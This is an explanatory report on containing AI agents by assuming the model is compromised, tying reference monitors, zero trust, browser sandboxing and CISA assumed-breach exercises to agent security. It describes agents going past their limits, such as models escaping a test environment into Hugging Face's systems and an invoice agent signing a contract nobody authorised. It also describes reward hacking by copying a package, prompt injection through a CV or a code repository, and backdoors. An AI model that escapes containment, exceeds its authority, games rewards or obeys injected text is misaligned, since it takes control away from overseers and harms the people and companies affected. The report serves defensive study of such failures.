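# Red-teaming and containing AI systems on the assumption that the model is compromised

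## What it means to assume the model is compromised

Assuming that an AI model is compromised means designing and testing the system around it as if the model might act against its owner, and limiting in advance what it could do. The approach comes from computer security, where defenders have long planned for an intruder who is already inside. It matters for AI because models now run programs, send messages and change files on people's behalf.

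A large language model on its own only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from a prompt and the text so far. Its weights, the numbers that determine those predictions, are learned from large amounts of data. Access to tools turns a model into an agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work on computer systems for people by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The model requests an email search, reads the results, requests more if it needs them, and then requests that the summary be saved. At each step the model only proposes an action in text, and other software carries it out.

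That other software is the harness. It gives the model its instructions, forwards the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, a harness does not isolate anything by itself. Isolation has to come from the environment where the actions run. A sandbox is a restricted environment that might, for example, let a program read only one folder and block all egress (outgoing network traffic). Containment depends on being able to refuse an action after the model proposes it and before other software executes it.

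### How a model comes to act against its operator

A model is compromised if nobody can safely trust the actions it proposes, whatever the reason. The best-known reason is prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. Databases have a similar weakness, which programmers can fix by making the database engine keep commands and data apart. David C argues that this fix does not work for language models, because a model has no separate channels for commands and data, only text from which it predicts the next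 token. Developers can therefore make injection rarer but may never eliminate it. The article advises limiting what a successful injection can do, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

An attacker can also compromise the model before deployment. Someone who slips examples into the training data, or alters the weights after training, could plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. This takes more access than hiding a line in a CV. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, mentions poisoned data and hostile retraining only briefly, as threats from attackers with additional access. None of the eleven real-world attacks on agents that it analyses used either method.

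The remaining routes to compromise need no attacker. Training rewards a model for outputs that score well, but an output can score well without being what the developers wanted. Researchers call exploiting this gap reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package. It instead obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. OpenAI found that such complex cheating became more common over one training run and that the training reinforced it, which may have made the resulting model more likely to use similar tricks later.

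A model can also pose a risk simply by persisting at a task. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI partly blames the incident on agents that rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI (2026) had earlier called them "hyperfocused" on solving the test. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model that works at a problem for longer has more chances to take an action nobody wanted. The company paused internal use of one such model after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed.

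Milder cases of an agent exceeding its authority look like initiative. OpenAI's enterprise guide describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor and the amount may fall within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract.

### Why the cause can stay unknown

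Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks to its agents into users who misuse them, models that misbehave and outsiders who attack. An operator whose agent has just tried to send a customer list to a strange address may not be able to tell which of these is the cause, but a containment design can work without identifying it. If passwords and keys never enter the sandbox, for example, nothing inside can leak them.

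*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) gives a more general version of the argument. Its threat model puts misaligned, prompt-injected and actively malicious models in a single category and allows for a model that cooperates fully with an attacker. On this reasoning, a prompt injection does real harm only if private data reaches a destination it should not, or untrusted text triggers an action outside the agent's permissions. The causes are numerous and hard to observe, but there are far fewer routes to harm, and a designer can guard those.

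*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) considers attackers ranging from naive to adaptive, the last of which is a fully compromised model that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack the researchers have collected. Since such a model does nothing to resist the attacker, any protection must come from the system around it. The defence succeeds if the system blocks every call that would change or send something and differs from what the user's request authorised.

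This design depends more heavily on the monitor that checks requests, the policy, the tools and the channel through which people give approval. Security engineers call such parts the trusted computing base. They all have to work correctly, and the threat model excludes attacks that compromise them. The cause of the model's compromise matters again here because it affects how persistently the model will attack these parts. A model that follows a stray instruction on a web page may try one forbidden action and stop. A capable model that keeps trying to finish its task may search the boundary for weaknesses, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the model as a potential attacker of the trusted base. The paper holds that its requirements apply whatever the cause. Its evidence is stronger for outside attackers, who appear in all eleven of its case studies, than for models acting on their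 own, for which it relies mainly on the July break-out.

### The difference from ordinary red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. When the target is an AI model, testers usually measure how often they can make it misbehave. In May 2026 Anthropic reported these rates for its Claude Opus 4.7 model on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

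Those rates are low, but they are not zero. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something guarantees it only with some probability, which changes with the inputs and the context. An attacker chooses the inputs, so if a model acting as gatekeeper refuses correctly 99% of the time, the attacker will look for inputs that fall in the other 1%.

A test that assumes the model is compromised takes the misbehaviour as given and examines how far the damage spreads. In another example from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software component and switch off a security test. A team red-teaming the model would record a success as soon as the agent tried to comply. A team testing containment would start from that attempt and check whether the repository rejects the change,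 whether the agent has the authority to merge its own work, and whether anything harmful reaches production. For OpenAI, the purpose of the exercise is to separate the attempted action from the completed impact. A research field called AI control also starts from the assumption that the model is compromised.

The two kinds of test address different parts of the risk. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows each time the agent gains abilities or access. By May 2026 Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. In April 2026 it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the potential damage too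 great. A model's red-team scores can therefore improve from one release to the next while the worst damage it could do increases, and the scores alone will not show that increase.

### Assume breach and zero trust

The premise is older than language models. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, dates the "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009 and describes it as a correction to focusing only on keeping attackers out. In 2004, the Jericho Forum had publicised the related idea that a machine's position on a network is a poor reason to trust it. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined "zero trust" for the broader approach.

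The standard reference on zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It explains that defending a perimeter does nothing to stop attackers who get through it from moving between machines. It compares the protected network to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted and can move freely around the boarding area. Zero trust makes the boarding area as small as possible and moves the checkpoint closer to each resource. The publication tells designers to "assume that an attacker is present in the environment" and to give each user, program and device only the access it needs.

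The US National Security Agency's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) contains the example closest to the AI case. It treats an outsider who has taken over an employee's device and an employee with malicious intentions as one scenario, since both can log in properly. Dividing the network into segments and restricting which data the account can reach limits the damage and gives defenders a better chance of noticing, though the agency does not claim that this prevents the compromise. It also warns that administrators tire of denying access by default and always assuming a breach is under way, and that the benefits fade if they stop. The US government's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* of January 2026 still lists "assume breach" as an operating principle.

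A compromised AI agent is more like a malicious insider than an outside intruder. Much of zero trust consists of checking who is making a request, and a compromised model passes that check because it is the right program on the right machine with valid credentials. OpenAI's guide therefore adds a test of whether the action is part of the task the user gave the agent. The invoice agent fails this test even though it has every credential it needs.

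### Incidents, catastrophes and the reach of an agent

A design that assumes the model is compromised has to define disaster as something more than the compromise itself. OpenAI's guide defines an agent incident as a failure or misuse that causes, or could plausibly cause, an unauthorised effect. It grades severity by what changed, what is still active, and whether other deployments may be exposed.

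The scale ends with events that people can no longer stop. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works on loss of control over AI and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them. It compared the scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The scenarios fell into three bands. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are not severe and persistent enough for the higher bands. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people could still contain, though only with heavy sacrifice, and "strict" loss of control covers damage that they could not contain.

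Whether harm can be reversed is separate from whether it can be stopped, because an event can end and still leave permanent damage. A catastrophe is harm on an enormous scale that nobody can undo or interrupt. A leak of one medical record can't be undone, but it is an incident because it harms one person and someone can prevent the next leak. The July 2026 break-out was a serious incident by this standard, because although the agents reached another company's production servers, staff at the two companies could still shut the activity down.

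OpenAI's guide gives three terms for judging in advance how bad an agent's failure could be. The table applies them to one of the guide's examples, an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply before it goes out.

| Term | Meaning | The customer-case agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachable surface | The data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach | Sensitive customer records, the drafting tool, and any outside address it can contact |
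| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible with security controls in force | Disclosure of those records through any permitted path that the approval step does not cover |
| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision | By the reply route, a finished draft; by an uncovered path, the disclosure itself |

Approval lowers the maximum completed effect only on the route it guards. The agent has still read the records, which is why OpenAI recommends limiting data access as well as outgoing actions. Tools also have to be judged in combination. An agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside has a way to leak that data, even though either ability alone may be acceptable. The three terms help a security team compare deployments and find where a stronger control belongs, but the guide attaches no unit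 or formula to any of them.

### What the assumption does not claim

Assuming that the model is compromised is a precaution, not a finding that it is hostile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that treating the model as untrusted neither assumes nor rules out misalignment or backdoors. Similarly, a company can plan for hacked laptops without accusing its staff, even though most of the laptops are fine.

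Good training still matters under this assumption, because a well-behaved model puts less strain on the defences around it, and those defences are sometimes thin. Where an agent runs without a strong sandbox, Anthropic relies more on the model layer, including an automatic check in its coding tool that catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute. Tightening the outer limits instead can get in the way of legitimate work and push people towards tools that nobody supervises.

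Outer limits cannot catch harm from permitted actions done badly. The coding agent may propose a subtly wrong fix, and the customer-case agent may write a misleading summary. A policy that allows code proposals and summaries will let both through. The remaining defences are the quality of the model and the attention of whoever reads its work.

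## Security principles for a component that cannot be trusted

The basic design for limiting an untrusted program is about fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs for it. Locked rooms and encrypted lines kept outsiders away but could not stop someone with a valid account from writing a program that read other people's secrets. A panel that studied the problem for the Air Force called such a person a malicious user. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's conclusions. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson explains that the term avoids pointless arguments about motive, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee call for the same defence. Threat models for AI agents set aside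 the cause of a model's misbehaviour for much the same reason.

### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. The list works like a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted kinds of use, such as reading or writing, in the cells.

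A monitor must meet three requirements. First, it must be tamper-proof, because a program that could alter the monitor could give itself any permission. Second, it must check every attempt at access. Anderson counts any program that designers exempt from the check as part of the security apparatus, so that program has to meet the same standards. Third, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works.

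Anderson found that no commercial system of the day qualified. The report's example is a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The register alone was therefore not a reference monitor. The operating system could be counted as the monitor instead, but with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since testers had broken into it several times.

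The size requirement matters because attacking a system can reveal flaws but can't show that none are left. For this reason, Anderson doubted the value of "tiger teams", the red teams of the time. Every known tiger team had succeeded. If one had failed, the owner would have learned only that the system's security was unknown.

The monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, along with the hardware, the stored policy and whatever isolates programs from each other. These parts are "trusted" only in the sense that security depends on them, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust them.

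### Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each valuable object, with one door and a guard who checks everyone who wants to enter. They saw that it is hard to prove such a system works, because someone would have to anticipate every possible threat to show that no unauthorised use will ever happen. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

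| Principle | Rule | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple | Unwanted ways in, which normal use never reveals and only close inspection finds |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | Exposure of things the designers forgot to consider |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | Paths around the check, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance |
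| Open design | Keep the keys secret, not the mechanism | Loss of protection once attackers learn how the system works |
| Separation of privilege | Require two separate keys where feasible | Loss through a single accident, deception or breach of trust |
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only what the job needs | Wide damage from one error or one misused permission |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little machinery between users as possible | Unintended information paths between users, and faults that harm all of them |
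| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | Mistakes by people whose idea of the controls differs from how they work |

The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. A system with these defaults refuses everything except what a rule permits, so a faulty rule usually locks out someone who should have access, and that person complains. In a system that permits everything except what a rule forbids, a faulty rule lets in someone who should be kept out, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

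The principle of least common mechanism gets less attention than the others, but it applies directly to AI agents. Two sandboxes that share a service can pass information through it, and a shared package service was one of the weak points in the July 2026 break-out.

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered the work factor, a principle from physical security that compares the effort needed to break a lock with the resources of the likely burglar. They thought it applied poorly to computers. One can calculate how long it takes to guess a four-letter password, but attackers mostly get in by finding a mistake in the software, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take. The same uncertainty applies to how long a sandbox would hold a persistent AI agent.

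### The web browser as a worked example

A web browser runs code written by strangers, and the software that turns this code into a visible page is complicated and has a long history of bugs. In 2008 most browsers ran as a single program with the user's privileges. An attacker who exploited one serious bug in the page-drawing code could read the user's files or install malware.

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes the two parts of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. The rendering engine, which interprets web pages, runs in a sandbox. The browser kernel runs outside the sandbox and handles the network, the disk, the screen and the stored passwords. The kernel treats the rendering engine as a black box that takes in web code and returns a picture. After downloading a website's icon, the kernel sends even that small image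 to the rendering engine for decoding, so that a flaw in the image decoder cannot give an attacker control of the kernel.

Suppose a page needs an image. The rendering engine is not supposed to use the network directly, so it sends the kernel a request containing the image's address. The kernel then checks its policy to see whether this copy of the rendering engine may request that kind of address. Any copy may request ordinary web addresses, but almost none may request addresses that point to files on the user's disk. If the kernel decides to allow the request, it fetches the image and returns the contents in its response. If it refuses, the rendering engine gets nothing.

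Shortly before the first public release, the Chromium team found a flaw that tested this path. One of the rendering engine's parsers failed to stop a web page from requesting addresses it should not have had access to, and the engine forwarded the requests to the kernel unchecked. The kernel protected the user's disk by refusing every request for a local file, but it served the requests for other websites because its policy allowed any web address.

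Permissions can also change while the browser is running. The kernel displays the dialog in which a user chooses a file to upload, then records that this copy of the rendering engine may upload that file. The permission is broader than the task needs, because it lets that copy of the engine send the file to any website for as long as it keeps running.

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues worked out where each of the 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008 would have been in Chromium. Fifty-four of them let an attacker run any code. The sandbox would have limited the damage from 38 of those, about 70%. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, where the sandbox does not help. Eight of those 11 came from poor checking of what the browser passed to the operating system, and more sandboxing would probably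 not have fixed them.

Chromium's kernel was still much too large by Anderson's standard. It had about 700,000 lines of code, compared with roughly a million in the rendering engine. Chromium met the size requirement only in a relative sense, by moving the code with the worst security record out of the trusted part.

A compromised rendering engine could still obtain every website's cookies (the small files that keep a user logged in), read every password saved in the browser, and read pages from servers behind a company's firewall. The browser kernel did not distinguish between websites. Only the rendering engine enforced the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one site from reading another's data. This design kept the kernel's checks simple and avoided breaking existing websites.

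#### Site Isolation

Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, assume that an attacker already controls a rendering process. The attacker can read everything in the process's memory and send false messages to the rest of the browser, such as a request for a bank's cookies made to look as if it came from the bank's own page.

One browser design limits each rendering process to a single website, and the browser keeps its own record of which site that is. When a process requests cookies or a saved password, the browser relies on this record and ignores any identity given in the request. An uncompromised process has no reason to request another site's private data, so the browser can treat such a request as a sign of compromise and shut the process down.

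Web pages routinely load pictures and scripts from other sites, so the browser can't refuse every cross-site request. The design therefore also has to check responses, using a filter that withholds the formats most likely to carry private data, such as web pages and structured data files, before they reach the process.

With these checks in force, a compromised process could get cookies, passwords and stored data only for its own site. It could still read images, media, scripts and style sheets from other sites, as well as any data file that the filter failed to recognise. It could also attack other parts of the same site, because the design separates registered domains from each other but not the subdomains within them. The filter breaks the rule of fail-safe defaults, because it lets a response through unless it can confirm that the content is of a protected type. A stricter filter would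 have broken the many websites that label their files wrongly.

The change raised Chrome's memory use by 9 to 13% and lengthened page loading by less than 2.25%. The engineering was a much heavier burden, taking five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Chrome launched the design on desktop in July 2018 to protect against Spectre, a class of attack that exploits the processor to read memory that should be off limits. Chrome 77 added protection against fully compromised processes, according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019).

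Reis and colleagues report that in the six months after the 2018 launch, Google received two reports of flaws that let one site read another's data, down from nine in the six months before. The numbers are small, but the drop is what one would expect from the design. The team expected attackers to turn to bugs in the isolation itself and to the data it leaves unprotected.

### Five principles for agents

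*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this architecture to AI agents, with the model in place of the compromised rendering process. The boundary is every interface through which the agent can affect something protected, including files, commands, network connections and anything it saves for later. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can widen it. The paper does not count a forbidden action as a security violation if the monitor blocks it before it happens.

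The trusted computing base in this scheme includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. The monitor can consist of several pieces, such as a proxy for network traffic and a gateway for tool calls, as long as together they check every action that matters for security and nothing can bypass them. The model and most of its tools are outside the trusted base.

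The paper judges agents by five principles. Least privilege and complete mediation come from Saltzer and Schroeder, and tamper resistance is Anderson's first requirement. Secure information flow governs where data may go after a program has legitimately obtained it. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this in 1975 as putting "strings" on information, and found that few systems could do it. The last principle, the human weak link, is close to their principle of psychological acceptability, but it also covers administrators who set policies too loosely and developers who introduce bugs into the monitor.

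As evidence, the paper lists the principles that each of eleven real attacks on agents violated, but the lists in its table differ slightly from those in its written case studies.

| Principle | Requirement | Violations in the paper's table | Violations in its case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data must not reach untrusted places | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
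| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent cannot alter the trusted computing base | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for human error | 2 | 1 |

The table and the case studies differ on three attacks. For an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature, the case study adds least privilege. For one on the code editor Cursor, it adds complete mediation and tamper resistance. For one on ChatGPT Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, only the table includes the human weak link. These differences do not change the order of the principles, but they suggest that deciding which principle an attack violated is partly a matter of judgement.

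The score of eleven out of eleven for information flow is less surprising given how the paper defines a violation. Most of the attacks were data thefts, which violate the principle by definition. The paper also counts it as a violation when an agent accepts instructions from an unknown source, which covers nearly any prompt injection. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the published work of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who also co-authored the earlier paper by Christodorescu and colleagues that used the same cases. Because the attacks were hand-picked, the counts are weak evidence of how often each principle fails in practice.

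The count for least privilege is more useful to a designer. In more than half the cases, the agent had access its task did not require, and an operator can often remove such access without new research. Removing all of it is much harder. The paper states that its principles could have prevented the attacks "if realized", but for several of the eleven attacks it acknowledges that the right permissions depend on the task and that nobody yet has a reliable way to determine them.

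### Why agents fit the old architecture badly

A phone app does a fixed set of things. Its developer knows what they are, chooses permissions from a list and asks the user to accept them. Anyone can examine the code to see whether the app needs them all. An agent has no fixed function to examine, because it works from a request in ordinary language that might be different every time.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, to say that the job is done. The right policy for this task would let the agent open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but would block access to the rest of GitLab and the user's other browser sessions. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request.

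Now the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, so its permissions should change. One safe way to change them is to clear the agent's working memory and derive a new policy from the new request, but the agent then loses everything it has learned so far. Keeping the memory means revising the policy while the memory still contains text from untrusted sources, some of which may be intended to influence the revision. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that protection becomes much more complex when running programs can request changes to their own permissions, as agents routinely do.

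Chromium could handle a change of permission during use because the user's choice in the upload dialog showed exactly which file to release. A sentence typed to an agent can have several meanings, so it may not show exactly what the user wants to permit.

#### New instructions in the middle of a task

Agents also need to follow some instructions that their users never gave them, such as the documentation for a tool they have to use. An agent summarising issue 745 might find that the issue depends on another and decide to summarise both. The user would probably be pleased, but the agent has changed its task because of something it read, which is also how prompt injection works. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the text came from and how far it changed the task.

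Web pages have a comparable problem because they load scripts from other sites while running. Browsers can apply rules based on the known address a script comes from, and can run the script in a compartment with restricted permissions. Agents lack both safeguards, because text in a model's context often carries no reliable record of its source, and developers have no dependable way to put one paragraph in a compartment while the model reads it alongside the rest. The most developers can do is train a model to give some sources priority over others.

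#### The semantic gap

Even a perfect policy needs a place where software can enforce it. Conventional computers have layers, and each layer can enforce rules about the things it handles. The operating system can stop a browser from writing to a certain folder, but it can't recognize cookies, so the browser enforces the rules about those. Security engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between the concepts in a policy and what the enforcing layer can observe.

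This gap is wide in agents because there are few layers between a general instruction and a very specific action. A company may want a rule such as "do not share sensitive data", but the monitor receives a command or a click at a screen position, with nothing to mark it as sensitive. A rule about clicks would break as soon as a website moved a button, and formal policy languages cannot express the judgement needed for a rule about sensitivity.

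ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, enforces its policies on the messages that the browser sends to websites. A posted comment has to leave the browser as a message, however the agent clicks and types, and software can identify it there. The approach depends on information from the people who run each website, and it covers only what agents do through a browser. An agent that also runs shell commands and calls other services needs a suitable checkpoint for each of them, or mediation is incomplete.

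#### A second model as the monitor

Since the judgement involves meaning, it could be given to another language model, which reads each proposed action and decides whether the user would want it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects this as the sole safeguard because the model's error rate has no mathematical basis when an attacker chooses the inputs. Encryption also protects data only with a certain probability, but that probability rests on mathematical problems believed to be too hard for any attacker to solve. There is also no exact statement of what the monitoring model should allow, so there is nothing to verify it against. Christodorescu and colleagues compare relying on such a model to building memory protection on a hardware switch that works only some of the time.

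*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences built into models help and that controls outside the model have drawbacks, and it does not ask developers to choose between them. It cites Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which combines a model's assessment of each action with fixed permission rules and an optional sandbox. But it requires something other than a model to authorise every protected action.

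The paper proposes using models at an earlier stage, to translate the user's request into a formal policy that ordinary software then enforces. Several systems already enforce formal policies reliably. The translation is the weak step, and existing systems typically leave it to a language model without checking the result. Ideally, the policy would allow exactly what the request allows in every situation the agent could reach, but no procedure can test this directly because the request is ambiguous.

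Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to make errors when they had to express their wishes in a radically different language. In an AI system, the model translates those wishes for the user, who may never see the translation. If the model misreads "tidy up my inbox" as permission to delete, even a flawless reference monitor will approve every deletion.

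## Exercises that begin with the attacker inside

A containment design that looks sound on paper can still contain a policy that approves the wrong action. One way to find such a mistake is to have someone act as the compromised component and see how far they get, which security teams call an assumed-breach exercise. The attacker starts with a program already running inside the system or with a valid account on it.

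### How an exercise runs

The organisers of an exercise first decide what the attacker already has. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. To represent a compromised model in that agent, the organisers could let a tester request any tool call the agent can request, with the agent's credentials and from inside its sandbox. The tester gets no control over the monitor or the policy, because those belong to the trusted computing base. Testing what happens when either of those is compromised would be a separate exercise.

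The tester also needs an objective that is clearly either met or not, such as sending an invented customer's record to an address outside the company. "Find weaknesses" is a poor objective because nobody can tell when the tester has failed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which tests other organisations' networks by attacking them, gives its teams specific objectives of this kind. In one assessment, the goal was to gain access to certain sensitive business systems, according to OODA Loop's *CISA releases red team assessment on critical infrastructure*.

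Rules of engagement set out which systems the testers may touch, how they can prove access without copying real data, and who can stop the exercise. For an agent, the rules must also cover outside services, because an agent with network access can send requests to a company that never agreed to take part, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

Only a few people inside the organisation, whom CISA calls trusted agents, know about the exercise. The security staff aren't told, so that they respond as they would to a real intruder. The trusted agents can tell the exercise from a real attack, stop it if something goes wrong, and pass on urgent findings. In early 2023 a CISA team got into a large federal agency through a web server with a known flaw, and promptly told the trusted agents. The agency still took more than two weeks to install the available fix.

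Testers log what they did and when, and the organisers compare that log with the defenders' alerts to see how long they went unnoticed and which actions raised no alert. In the 2023 exercise, CISA's team left the system logs in place so that the defenders could reconstruct the whole intrusion. Any suspicious event missing from the testers' log needs investigating, because it may be the work of a real intruder.

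The two sides then go through the record together. In CISA's exercise, this stage took three of the roughly eight months. CISA's testers met regularly with the tested agency's staff, showed them why existing detection rules had missed certain behaviour, proposed new rules and evaluated the improvements. A retest should repeat the original route and try some close variants, since a hurried repair may block only the exact steps in the report.

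### Why testers skip the break-in

The plainest reason to start an exercise with the attacker already inside is that breaking in can take weeks that the team could spend testing the internal defences. CISA (2023) described an assessment in which the team had a workable plan for reaching a second sensitive system but ran out of time to complete it.

The waste would be worse with a language model. Anthropic reports that a single prompt injection succeeds against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a tester who had to compromise the model with real injections would need about a thousand independent attempts, on average, to begin a single test of the containment. Nearly all of that effort would go into measuring the model, which other tests already do.

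A failed break-in also leaves the inner defences untested, and they may be poor. The EU's rules for testing financial firms address this problem. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, firms that regulators select must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. Testers imitate the attackers the firm is likely to face, and attack its live systems for at least twelve weeks. If they get stuck, the small control team that knows about the test can give them a "leg-up", meaning information or access they failed to obtain themselves, so that the test can continue from the next stage. Afterwards the testers and the firm's defenders replay the attack together.

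The results of individual banks' tests are generally confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often testers need a leg-up or what they find after one. A bank reading its own results has to keep track of which access the testers gained themselves and which it gave them, because an exercise that starts inside provides no evidence about how likely an attacker is to get that far.

### Multics and the user with an account

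The US Air Force's data centre at the Pentagon needed the kind of shared computer that Anderson's panel had studied. Without one, the military had to dedicate each machine to a single level of secrecy, which by one estimate cost the Air Force up to $100 million a year. The leading candidate was Multics, an operating system that let many users share one large computer. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes how an Air Force team tried to defeat the system's protections from March 1972 to June 1973, using machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an Air Force laboratory.

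The Multics evaluation was an assumed-breach exercise, though it wasn't called one. It was mainly concerned with Anderson's malicious user, who already has a valid account. Multics was also a credible target, because Anderson's panel had identified its type of hardware as well suited to a reference monitor, and the evaluators started from the hypothesis that one could be added without changing what users saw.

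The team found weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the procedures for maintaining the system. It showed that an intruder could forge a user identity that the system treated as unforgeable, alter the audit trail, and plant a trap door (a hidden way back in) in the system's own code. The team also wrote a program called the Subverter, which repeatedly tested the hardware's protections, much as automated boundary tests do today.

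Karger and Schell (2002) judged in *Thirty Years Later* that subverting the protection mechanism with malicious software had been considerably more important than any individual flaw. Repairing the flaw that let an intruder in does not remove whatever the intruder left behind. The altered audit trail also shows why exercises should keep their record on a machine that the tester cannot reach.

Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not certifiably secure and could not serve a mixed group of users with and without clearances. But they also found its design significantly better than that of other systems of the day, and good enough for a "benign" setting in which every user held at least a Secret clearance. After a disappointing exercise, an operator could similarly keep an AI agent in service but restrict it to less sensitive data.

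### What defenders noticed in three CISA exercises

The 2023 advisory on the team that ran out of time concerned a large, multi-site organisation that CISA judged to have a mature approach to security. The testers first tried to stay hidden and then tried to provoke a response, but nobody noticed them in either phase. A preventive control did keep them out of one sensitive system, which asked for a second login factor.

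CISA's exercise at the federal agency went much the same way. The testers stayed undetected throughout the first phase, although they switched to cruder methods towards the end to attract attention. One of their programs malfunctioned and sent 8 gigabytes of network traffic in a single afternoon, and the agency's tools did not classify it as unusual. The agency eventually had to combine logs from individual machines, the internal network, outgoing traffic and the login system to work out the full extent of the intrusion.

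Some of the agency's internal boundaries worked better than its detection. The testers took over all of one network segment but could not cross from it into the main office network, because they found no credentials there that worked in both. They had to get into the office network separately, by tricking an employee. Inside it, an identity-management system blocked several common ways of misusing stolen credentials. However, the testers used privileged accounts that had never been enrolled in that system, a failure of what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. The testers also reached a partner organisation, because its network was configured to trust the agency's.

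In August 2026 CISA published two assessments that come closer to an experiment, because its team attacked two organisations at the same time with similar methods. Organisation A provided government services and Organisation B ran water systems. Both had asked to take part.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First access | Four workstations, through emails sent from an internal address | Three workstations, through malicious links |
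| Defenders' first response | Alerts of low and medium severity, with no action | All three workstations isolated within 20 minutes |
| Access afterwards | The testers kept what they had taken | Trusted agents provided an equivalent machine |
| Furthest reach | Control of the whole domain, sensitive business systems and cloud services | The same, and a machine on the edge of the industrial control network |
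| Later detections | None | The machine on the edge of the control network, and a suspicious cloud login |

At Organisation A, thousands of false alarms, many of them ranked as more serious, hid the genuine alerts. The organisation had several security centres, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that their staff did not communicate with each other or see each other's detection tools. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that analysts looked at one alert caused by the testers but dismissed it as a false alarm because they could not find out who owned the server involved. The testers confirmed that nobody had noticed them by reading the security team's email.

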